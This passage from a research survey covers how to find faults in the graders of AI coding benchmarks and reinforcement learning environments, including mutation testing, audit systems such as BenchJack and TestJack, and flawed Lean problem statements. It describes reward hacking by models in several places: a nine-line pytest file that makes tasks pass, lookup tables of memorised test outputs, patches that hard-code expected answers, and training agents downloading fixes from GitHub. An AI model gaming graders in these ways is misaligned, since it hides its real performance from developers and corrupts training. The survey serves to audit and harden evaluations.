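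*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) used both extended suites to measure how well different methods find gaps in a test suite. It counted a mutant as useful if it passed the original tests but failed at least one of the added ones. Of the mutants from mutmut, a tool that applies fixed rules, 4.4% were useful on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP. For language models that saw the problem and a correct solution, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%. When the prompt also contained the tests and an instruction to get past them, the rates rose to 87.7% and 79.1%. The models had one attempt at each problem and could not run their code.

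A developer could use this method to find holes in a grader with little effort, by asking a model for wrong programs that pass. The same figures also show a risk in training, because a model that knows or can guess the tests can easily write many such programs.

Mutation testing also gives a rough measure of how strong a grader's own tests are. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeAssay* that the hidden tests that grade their 185 Python tasks killed 74.8% of mutants, against 82.6% for the complete suite. Some of the surviving mutants behave exactly like the original program, for example when the changed line has no effect on the result, so they are not bugs the tests missed. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are of this kind. No program can reliably identify all of them, so someone has to read the surviving mutants.

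More recent work suggests that hand-written tests still let wrong programs through, even at a professional contest site. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had AI agents write tests for problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest. The tests exposed faults in 589 programs that AtCoder had accepted, across 74 problems. Of these programs, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. A validator confirmed that each input obeyed the limits in the problem statement, which guards against the unfair inputs that Liu and colleagues had to exclude by hand.

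### Property-based tests written by a language model

All these experiments had a reference solution, a stricter grader or a set of trusted tests to show which outputs were wrong. Property-based testing can work without any of these, but someone has to write the rules that the code is checked against. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to do this. The agent read a module's code and documentation, inferred rules that the code was meant to follow, and wrote Hypothesis tests for them. When a test failed, the agent assessed whether the code or the test was at fault, and reported the failures it judged to be real bugs.

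The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages, and it produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 reports. They agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and then settled their differences by discussion. They accepted 56% of the sample as valid bugs and considered 32% worth sending to the package's developers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 may be lower.

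Two of the bugs resemble grader faults. A NumPy function occasionally returned negative values from a distribution that has none, because of rounding errors. A range rule catches this kind of violation. In another package, a function that should give different outputs for different inputs returned the same value for every list, because it processed the return value of Python's `sort` method, which changes a list in place and returns `None`. A grader with that mistake could treat any two lists as equal.

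Other reports described behaviour that the developers had intended. For example, the agent reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers explained that this came from a difference between calendars. The rules can also be too weak. One example in the agent's instructions is that sorting a list leaves its set of items unchanged, but a sort that drops duplicates would still pass this check.

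The agent's runs cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Dividing by the 56% that were valid gives the researchers' estimate of $9.93 per valid bug, and dividing by the 32% worth reporting gives about $17. Neither figure includes the time people spend reading reports. If an engineer needed 15 minutes for each, reading all 984 would take 246 hours. Ranking the reports helps a great deal in deciding which to read first. Of the 21 that a model gave the highest score, Maaz and colleagues found 18 valid and 17 worth reporting.

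The experiment covered ordinary libraries, which usually document what each function should do. The only description of a grader may be a sentence or two in the task, so an agent would have less to infer rules from.

### Static checks on reinforcement learning programs

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) presents DRLinter, a static analyser for reinforcement learning that looks for a different class of bugs. DRLinter converts a program's source code into a graph of its main parts, such as the environment and the neural network, then searches the graph for patterns that indicate a mistake. One such mistake is never trying random actions, which may leave the program stuck with a mediocre strategy.

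DRLinter found the fault in all 15 programs where the researchers had planted one. In six real programs from questions on the forum Stack Overflow, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. Each run took under two seconds. However, the test was easy. The researchers planted the faults that their rules describe, sometimes in several versions to trigger a rule in different ways, and they took the six real programs from the collection they had studied to draw up the list of faults. All six programs were faulty, so the result gives little indication of how many false alarms DRLinter would raise on correct code.

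The more serious limit for reward code is that Nikanjam and colleagues excluded general programming errors from the start, and so left out overflow, mismatched types and empty lists. When they showed their list of faults to 19 developers and researchers, two said it lacked generic coding problems, such as a wrong data type, and three brought up the definition of the problem or its reward. Nikanjam and colleagues replied that reward definitions are not directly a matter of program faults.

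Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, included reward functions when they classified faults that developers had described online. One of their categories is a reward that does not cover everything the agent might do, which is a specification gap. They designed 15 kinds of mutation from these faults and built eight into their tool. The seven they left out include the two that would have altered the reward itself, by changing its scale or giving it less often. Both depend on how the environment computes its reward, so each environment would need its own version.

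The tool μPRL makes altered versions of a training program, called mutants, for example by shortening the training. The researchers trained ten agents with the original program and ten with each mutant, then tested them all on a set of scenarios. A set kills a mutant when the mutant's agents succeed at a significantly different rate from the original's. A demanding set killed 95% of the mutants for an agent that parks a car, 73% for one that lands a spacecraft and 10% for one that controls a humanoid robot. An easy set killed 20%, 8% and 5%, respectively. These percentages measure how well the scenarios test a trained agent. The experiment did not test any grader's code.

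### Fuzzing agents instead of graders

Most research on fuzzing in reinforcement learning also tests trained agents, and its vocabulary can mislead readers looking for work on graders. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with plain random testing. The inputs were starting conditions, such as the slope of the ground or the weather on a simulated road. A "crash" meant that the agent failed its task, as when a walking robot fell over, not that the code raised an exception.

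A fuzzer for agents changes the situation and records what the agent does, while a fuzzer for graders changes the agent's output and records the score. Agent fuzzing assumes that the rule for detecting failure is correct. If a simulator missed side collisions, the fuzzer would record a car that had just caused one as having driven safely.

Some of the methods would still suit graders. A failure counts only if the task was possible, so Kang and colleagues gave each failing situation to a second, independently trained agent and kept only those that agent could handle. *Gimitest* (2026) uses a metamorphic relation, which is that an agent that can balance a pole from a difficult position should also succeed from an easier one. It found more than 100 violations. Kang and colleagues also report that random testing did better than many of the specialised fuzzers on simple tasks, although researchers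 often leave it out of their comparisons. Since many graders are short functions, an experiment on them should include random testing.

### False alarms and engineers' time

Few experiments on graders count false alarms, but recent experiments on code in general show how much the choice of bugs affects the result. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on pairs of programs that were identical apart from a planted defect. The auditor blocked 90 of 92 defective versions and 11 of 92 clean ones. It also blocked the defective version of each of those 11 clean programs, so in these pairs it may have reacted to something other than the planted defect.

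On a separate set of 110 natural defects, the auditor blocked only 33 (30%). This rate is not cleanly comparable with the 98% for planted defects, because the planted defects in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* were designed so that the specification would determine whether the code was wrong. Natural bugs often lack such a specification, which is one reason to distrust a detection rate from planted bugs alone.

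Even the list of planted bugs can be wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted one rule violation into each record of an agent's actions. Some of these changes also broke a second rule. When an auditor reported the second violation, the scoring program counted this valid finding as a false alarm.

The closest measurements for reward code come from tests that language models write to repair a grader. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model for tests that would reject known wrong solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these tests, 61.9% also failed on the reference solution, so adding them to the grader would have made it reject correct solutions. Running each test on the reference solution filters out such tests if the reference is correct, but the reference solutions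 for 11% of HumanEval problems were wrong.

Asking another model to judge the tests was less reliable. Of the tests that passed this filter and that the judge approved, Rajan could check the effect of 42 by running them, and the judge was wrong about 16. The search for wrong solutions also produced false alarms. When the attacking model could not see the reference solution, 28 of the 91 supposed exploits that passed the tests were the reference solution with trivial differences. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls for the attacks and the checks that compared their results with the reference solutions.

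Formal proof can rule out some false alarms. In *SpecGuard* (2026), one AI agent writes an executable specification from the task description without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into the language of the proof checker Lean. The system then tries to prove that any program that follows the specification must fail at least one test. If Lean accepts the proof, the specification and the translated tests definitely conflict, but a mistake in either can still make a sound task look broken. The method is designed to find tests that reject correct programs. It can't detect a test suite that is merely too lenient, because such a suite doesn't conflict with the specification.

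Even fewer figures exist for engineers' time. Rajan cites the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, who spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480. That figure does not separate time spent on false alarms from time spent on repairs, and no second team worked without tools for comparison. No published experiment appears to have timed engineers while they used static analysis, fuzzing or property-based testing on reward code, or to have counted the false alarms they had to read.

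## Audits of released benchmarks and training sets

Unlike researchers who plant bugs in a grader, auditors of a released grader don't start with a complete list of its bugs. They have to argue that each thing they find is a fault, and they can't say what share of the faults they have found. But the faults they find arose naturally, in graders that developers already use to rank and train models.

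### Reading a benchmark's code

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems that CAISI examined, runs its tests in the same container (an isolated software environment with its own files) as the code that the model changed. The grader restores the original test files but does not remove other files that the model has added. The test program, pytest, automatically loads a configuration file if it finds one in the project, and code in that file can alter the results that pytest reports. Wang and colleagues describe a nine-line file that repairs nothing but makes nearly every task count as solved.

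They reviewed reported incidents of this kind and grouped the causes into eight classes. All the benchmarks in the table test AI agents. BenchJack, their auditing system, has Semgrep rules that cover all eight classes, and the last column lists the other static tools it can apply to each.

| Flaw class | Example | Other static tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the container that holds the model's changes | Dockerfile analyser, trust map |
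| Answers come with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers | Dockerfile analyser |
| The grader executes the model's input | AgentBench's database grader can run a submitted answer as Python code | Trust map, Bandit |
| The answer can give orders to a model acting as judge | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends | None |
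| Weak string matching | WebArena accepts a long answer that happens to contain the expected word | None |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | MLE-bench turns a crash during scoring into a missing score, which later code does not treat as a failure | None |
| The grader relies on output the model could have influenced | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file that the model can write beforehand | Trust map |
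| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one container control over the host computer's container system | Dockerfile analyser, Hadolint |

Bandit searches Python code for dangerous calls. The Dockerfile analyser and Hadolint read the files that specify how to build a container. The trust map shows where the grader reads files or data that the model could have written. It comes from the program's syntax tree, a structured form of the source code.

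BenchJack uses an AI coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first explores the benchmark, finds the scoring functions and maps the points where the model's output reaches them. It then goes through the eight classes of flaw and records the location, severity and affected tasks of each flaw it finds. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation, and it may not change the grader beforehand.

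The static tools only supply leads for the first two stages, because they miss many logic errors. Semgrep is the agent's only static tool for three of the eight classes. BenchJack's instructions warn the agent that some Semgrep rules raise false alarms and that the tools will certainly miss some flaws.

The system reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so one flaw can matter more than many others combined. A successful exploit proves that the flaws it uses are real, but the other reported flaws are based on the agent's reading of the code. The count covers the whole system's findings, so it doesn't show what the static tools would have found by themselves.

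### Exploits that turn out to be correct

An attacker that sees only the task can hack far fewer tasks than one that also reads the grader's code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks by any shortcut, without showing them the grader's code. The models could hack 323 of the tasks, or 16%. They could hack 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack, which reads the grader, got nearly full marks on Terminal-Bench with one exploit.

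A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task instead. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave all 4,848 passing attempts to another model, which classified 75% of them as hacks. People checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes.

Rajan replaced the judge with a comparison that runs the code. In this audit, first published in June 2026 and last revised in November, an attacking model writes up to three patches per task that are meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. A task counts as hackable if a patch passes and behaves differently from the reference solution. The audit first compares the lines changed by the patch with those changed by the reference solution. If they differ, another model writes a small program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the audit runs it on both versions.

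The first attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labeled as the fix to avoid. Its patches passed the tests on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the June version of the audit reported this rate as 28.6%. On three of those tasks, however, the only passing patches were identical to the reference solution or trivially different from it, so the corrected rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%. One of the remaining patches returns the exact text the test expects for any input of a certain type.

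A bug report may not specify the correct behavior for every input, so behavior that differs from the reference is not always wrong. Rajan therefore also counted the tasks where the difference appears on an input the report describes.

| Attacker | Any difference from the reference | Difference on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
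| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the benchmark. The last row is the closest of the three to training conditions because a policy in training normally has no access to the reference, though the attacker in that row still saw the tests. The 49 tasks come from only two software projects, so none of these rates is an estimate for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

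A task that an audit does not flag may still be hackable. In three runs with the same prompt, the stronger attacker found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together the runs found 35 different tasks, so each run missed at least six.

Leaderboard statistics are a poor substitute for checking exploits, although models should pass a task more often than its difficulty suggests if it accepts wrong patches. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was nearly as large, at 27.1 points, when the flagged group included every task whose tests Sonnet had passed, honestly or not, so most of the gap reflects how easy a task is to pass. With all three runs combined, Rajan found a modest additional effect of hackability (p = 0.014).

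Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An AI agent with up to an hour for each task failed to hack any of the 61 it finished, but a more conventional method found faults in the graders. Rajan then took the reference outputs for 40 tasks, damaged them in fixed ways, such as rescaling them, shuffling rows or inserting "not a number", and ran the graders on all 780 damaged versions, without using a language model. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the optimum were all "not a number".

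This method damages a correct output to test whether the grader checks every part of it. Ray's fuzzer did something similar with small graders, but here someone else had written and released the graders. Attackers instead look for shortcuts that a model might take. The faults this method finds may be harder for a policy to exploit, because the policy has to get near the right answer first, but the method needs only a reference output and a list of ways to damage it.

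### Repairing what an audit finds

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against BenchJack's exploit. Nearly all the original exploits then failed. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly hackable.

They attribute the difference to design. The benchmarks that stayed secure tended to have strong isolation, deterministic scoring and structured output. If a model's code runs in the same process as the grader, it may be able to change any check that a patch adds. Separating the two again requires moving the grader out of that process, which a patch to the scoring code cannot do.

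The explanation doesn't fit SWE-bench Pro, which was one of the four benchmarks where patching worked even though Wang and colleagues list a shared environment among its main flaws. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the hackable share below 10% on all four. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it fell to zero within three rounds, meaning that BenchJack could no longer write a working exploit.

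Zhong and colleagues patch graders with a loop of three models. A hacker attacks the grader, a fixer patches it, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a patch only if the solver still passes, because a grader that rejected everything would also block every attack. The hacker can read the grader's code, which gives a weak model some of the advantages of a stronger one. Fixers on different tasks share their patches.

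On KernelBench, the benchmark for GPU kernels, the loop used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its own attacks on the original grader and in none on the final one. To save time, however, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so it kept passing after the fixer blocked the function. The final grader rejected every honest kernel in the evaluation. After a later repair relaxed two of the defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and still stopped all the attacks.

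On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a model as the solver, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17%. The success rate of attacks based on hints from people who had studied the benchmark fell less, from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. For example, a fixer made one grader compare a program's gradients with the reference, which stopped a hack but also rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the formula.

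An October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), tested repaired graders against stronger attackers that could also read the grader's code. Its main result, according to Rajan, was that Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. Such repairs cannot fix the graders for some tasks. One such task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

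In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of model-written repair tests failed on the reference solution, with faults such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. A model acting as judge reported that such tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair.

Running the tests also exposed two ordinary implementation bugs in Rajan's own code, neither of which raised an error. The repair program looked up exploits by their position in a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of 20 texts did not match the exploits under repair. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Assertions that the stored exploit matched the one in the test log and that the whole patch had applied would have caught these bugs.

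### Wrong answers that already passed

Even if a grader can be exploited, a model may never find the exploit or may do the task instead. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five programming benchmarks and looked for requirements that those attempts broke.

Their system has an agent split the task description into separate requirements and compare three copies of the project: one with the model's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. A test that passes on the unpatched copy is not evidence of a repair. For each suspected mistake, the agent writes a test that must fail on the model's patch. The test must also pass on the reference, which guards against wrong expectations in the test. A second agent then checks the test against the task description alone and discards it if it requires anything the description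 does not, so that a patch is not failed merely for differing from the reference.

TestJack rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the attempts. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's developers had written its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests.

SWE-ABS, a system that strengthens each task's tests without using any attempts, rejected only 9.9% of the attempts that TestJack had rejected on three of the benchmarks. TestJack's own analysis of each task, also done without any attempts, caught 13.4%. When TestJack analyzed up to three attempts per task and reused the resulting tests on the other attempts, the share rose to 72.4%. A developer could do something similar before training by sampling attempts from the starting model, though these would not contain tricks that the policy learns later.

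These shares measure agreement with the full audit, which may itself be wrong. The cheaper version also rejected many attempts that the full audit had accepted, and only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues blame vague task descriptions for most of the disagreement, because a test that is fair to one solution can fail another for a choice the description left open. The cheaper version cost $4,037, which was 84.6% less than the full audit, so the full audit of the same 2,931 attempts cost about $26,000, or $9 each.

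Rajan also audited passing DeepSWE patches and found a far lower rate of wrong patches. Of 1,344 patches from five top models, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on something the instructions state. Two models reviewed these 542 and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9% of all the patches), judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

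The two audits covered different attempts, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but the 40% of patches that differ from the reference is close to TestJack's 43.5%. Most of the gap between the audits' rates seems to come from deciding which differences matter. One DeepSWE patch that TestJack criticises assigns values to part of a list correctly, except when the program assigns a list to a reversed version of itself. A strict reader would call that patch wrong, though many users would never notice the error. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. The true rate depends on a standard of correctness that neither the tests nor the instructions fully define.

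SWE-smith, which produces programming tasks for training, released 5,016 attempts that its developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts alongside the reference solutions, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on a case in the bug report. No person labelled these cases, but a model reviewed them and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 and added 32 others. The estimate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

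One wrong fix recognised the random numbers the test would generate and looked up the answers in a table. Another dropped the security checks from a login system. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. A language model had written these reports, which differed from the references on what the fix should do.

Other training sets had lower rates. The first review found 5.4% wrong fixes in a sample from R2E-Gym, and 2.3% of 384 attempts in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces were wrong under a stricter procedure. After a second pass through the SWE-smith data, Rajan had found 324 wrong fixes in all. For 290 of them, Rajan had a new test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. The probes for the original 873 attempts cost $45.88, about five cents per attempt. These figures count wrong examples in the data and don't measure their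 effect on a model, which training experiments address.

### Tests that reject correct work

The best-known figure about SWE-bench Verified, from an audit by OpenAI, concerns false negatives, which are correct solutions that the tests reject. Rajan describes the audit's finding this way, but Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI found flawed tests in over half of a sample and that incorrect solutions could pass them.

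OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6%) from a 500-task coding benchmark, choosing problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* correctly reports that the tests reject correct solutions, but applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. Because OpenAI chose the problems where this fault was most likely, the audit establishes only that at least 16% of all 500 tasks have it.

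This doesn't conflict with the audits of wrong patches, because a single set of tests can be too strict about one detail and fail to check another. According to The Decoder, the faulty tests required particular implementation details or checked functions that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had identified overly specific tests as a problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had 93 professional developers screen the original tasks, as Yao and colleagues recount, but many of the faults remained.

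Running the reference solution cannot reveal that a test is too specific, but running a second correct solution, written without seeing the first, could. Strong models can now write such solutions cheaply, but someone still has to verify that they are correct.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Many were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

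SWE-bench Pro's maintainers then spent the 404 engineer-hours on repairs and released a second version. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 of its tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, giving it one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible. The model hacked 23 of the tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but was instead a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Each of the 23 tasks now has a test that the reference solution passes and the hack fails. Another 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could not classify. Without the same attack on the first version, the result doesn't show how much the repairs helped, but easily found faults remained after more than 400 hours of expert work.

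### Faults that appeared during training

Outsiders carry out almost all public audits of graders, and do so after release. Developers of private training environments rarely publish their own findings, but Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did so in unusual detail in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model on 147 reinforcement learning environments. It audited environments before training began, but still merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run.

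The auditors continued their work while the model trained, starting a new round every one to three days. Each round covered about 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Automatic checks looked for rewards that were not finite numbers, sessions with more than one final result, and attempts to read the grader's files. They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, since that often means a constant answer is earning credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors reconstructed what the agents had built and checked what it did.

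The most common fault, found in sixty environments, was feedback that revealed part of the reference answer, often in an error message or in data attached to a result. SWE-rebench V2, for instance, listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission.

Blocking one shortcut often led the policy to another. In the OpenSWE environment, agents could find the correct fix in the project's version history. After the team removed it, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team then restricted network access by address, path and request type.

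In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler, which the grader ran on test programs that the agents could see. To catch memorised outputs, the grader also used altered copies of these programs, but it changed only names and spacing. One agent produced a table of outputs that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Rewriting constants and adding redundant brackets in the programs made the table fail on 98.6% of them.

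Other graders paid for answers that involved no work. In one graphics task, 93% of the visible tests for one function expected an error, so a driver that always reported an error did well. A cryptography task multiplied the share of valid inputs accepted by the share of invalid inputs rejected. A constant answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, as it should, but tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The usual repair was a measure that corrects for chance, such as Youden's J:

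J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

A program that always gives the same answer now scores 0, as does one that flips a coin, and a perfect program scores 1. The team also added tests requiring every trivial program to score about zero.

### How many of these faults could ordinary tools have caught?

Zarov and colleagues report how many environments had each type of fault, rather than classifying the 305 fixes individually. An environment can be counted under several types, and the counts total 334. The last column of the table is a judgement made in hindsight.

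| Type of fault | Environments | Could a conventional check have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment grades repeat submissions again | 48 | Yes: a property-based test that submits twice |
| Input that cannot be graded ends the session | 24 | Yes: fuzzing with malformed input |
| Crashes, stalls and memory limits | 49 | Yes: fuzzing with very large inputs, and load tests |
| Agents interfere with each other's files or counters | 24 | Yes: tests that run several agents at once |
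| Empty prompts or unstable task lists | 3 | Yes: a simple check of every task |
| Feedback reveals the reference answer | 60 | With the right rule: put a unique marker in the reference and search everything the model receives |
| Constant answers earn much of the score | 16 | With the right rule: trivial answers score about zero |
| Wrong grades and broken tasks | 34 | In part: tests can find swapped arguments, but not every wrong reference |
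| Failures of a model acting as grader | 11 | In part: fuzzing can find timeouts and empty replies |
| Honest work blocked, or results hidden | 23 | In part: run several correct solutions |
| The solution is available in the environment | 14 | In part: search files and version history, but not the whole internet |
| A program passes the work to an existing tool | 15 | Mostly not, until someone thinks of the trick |
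| Rewards favour the wrong behaviour | 11 | Mostly not |
| Tables of memorised outputs | 2 | Mostly not |

The first five rows make up 148 of the 334 entries (44%) and require only general rules that a tester could apply to any environment. Another 76 (23%) would each have needed one of two additional rules, both easy to reuse once written. Conventional checks might have caught some of the next 82 (25%) and would probably have missed most of the last 28 (8%). The first row counts every environment that adopted a shared fix, whether or not repeat submissions had caused trouble there. Excluding that row lowers the share for general rules to 35%.

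The general rules do best on reliability faults. None of the 148 entries belongs to the types that Zarov and colleagues group under reward hacking. Reliability faults still affect what a model learns. The team notes that wrongly returned zeros tend to coincide with particular behaviour, so the errors are systematic rather than random.

The estimate for leaked answers is probably too generous. A marker in the reference reveals a leak only if the test triggers the message containing the marker, and some messages appear only after an unusual error. The team writes that it first found many types of fault in the model's attempts, not in code review. It does not describe the tools it used before training, and it added some of the environments partway through the run, so the 305 fixes are not a count of the faults that one thorough audit missed.

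In one case, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one submitted a Rust program that merely started a server written in Python. The grader was supposed to run submissions in a sandbox that prevented this, but the sandbox could not start with the permissions it had, so the grader ran the program without it. No sandbox had ever been active. An ordinary test that tried a forbidden action and required it to fail would have shown this before the first training step.

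## Proof checkers as graders

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of a logic. It therefore avoids a weakness of graders built on tests, which can miss the one input that exposes an error. Developers use Lean, the best-known proof checker in AI research, to rank models that prove theorems and to reward them in training. If formal methods can make any grader trustworthy, they should be able to do so for a proof checker.

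### What the kernel certifies

A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof. Lean's front end reads the text, fills in what the author left implicit, and runs the proof's tactics, which are small programs that search for the next steps. This produces a long, fully explicit proof. A smaller program called the kernel checks that proof step by step. If the kernel accepts it, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything defined or proved so far. A scoring script outside Lean then decides whether the model's attempt counts as a success.

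The mathematical guarantee covers only the kernel's check that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation changes what the grader rewards. The front end and the scoring script are ordinary software, with the usual bugs. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to mislead the user or exploit bugs.

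### Statements that differ from the problem

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so its library gives default values to expressions that a mathematician would call undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, as does taking the square root of a negative number. In the natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 = 0. A statement can therefore look right but mean something else in these cases.

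Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their static checkers first look for a risky pattern, such as a subtraction a − b in the natural numbers. Each pattern has a guard, a condition that makes it safe. For a − b, the guard is b ≤ a. The checker uses Lean to try to prove the guard from the theorem's hypotheses, with tactics that search the hypotheses for the guard, simplify expressions, and solve linear inequalities. It issues a warning only if the proof fails. For example, if a theorem assumes n > 0 and contains n − 1, Lean can prove 1 ≤ n and the checker reports nothing, whereas a rule that only matched the pattern would flag every such subtraction.

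One problem in FormalMath, the largest of the five problem sets, is to show that M is a proper subset of N. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. The statement is true because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains all of M and also the number 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so subtraction stops at zero.

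| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the Lean version, N no longer contains 1 or 2, while M still contains 2. N is now a proper subset of M, which makes the statement false. The guard for this subtraction, 4b ≤ b², fails for b = 1, 2 and 3, so no tactic can prove it. Using integers instead of natural numbers would fix the statement.

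Some of the checkers can prove that a fault is real. One tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, looking for a case where the hypotheses hold but the conclusion is false. Another tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other, which would make the theorem vacuously true. A third looks for axioms, statements that a file asserts without proof. If a benchmark file asserts what a model should prove, the model can cite the axiom instead of proving it.

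Across 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, the checkers produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were certified faults, and the other 4,435 are warnings that someone has to read. Half of the certified faults are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Many problems appear in several versions, so these counts don't show what share of problems are faulty.

Many of these warnings may be false alarms, because the tactics can prove only about 60% of the guards that hold. For example, a file might define a type of positive real numbers and divide by one of them. The division is safe, but the checker may miss the positivity condition in the type's definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore had language models read the code around each warning and dismiss any that seemed false. On 55 hand-labelled warnings, the best model was right 83% of the time. That is a modest gain over treating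 every warning as real, which would have been right 76% of the time because 42 of the 55 were real.

Filtering by GPT-5.2 cut the ProverBench warnings from 427 to 277 and, according to the paper, kept every known real fault. This is hard to reconcile with the labelled test, where the same model dismissed 7 of the 42 real faults, also from ProverBench. The main results also list only 107 ProverBench warnings in the filtered categories, so the two counts probably come from different versions of the checkers.

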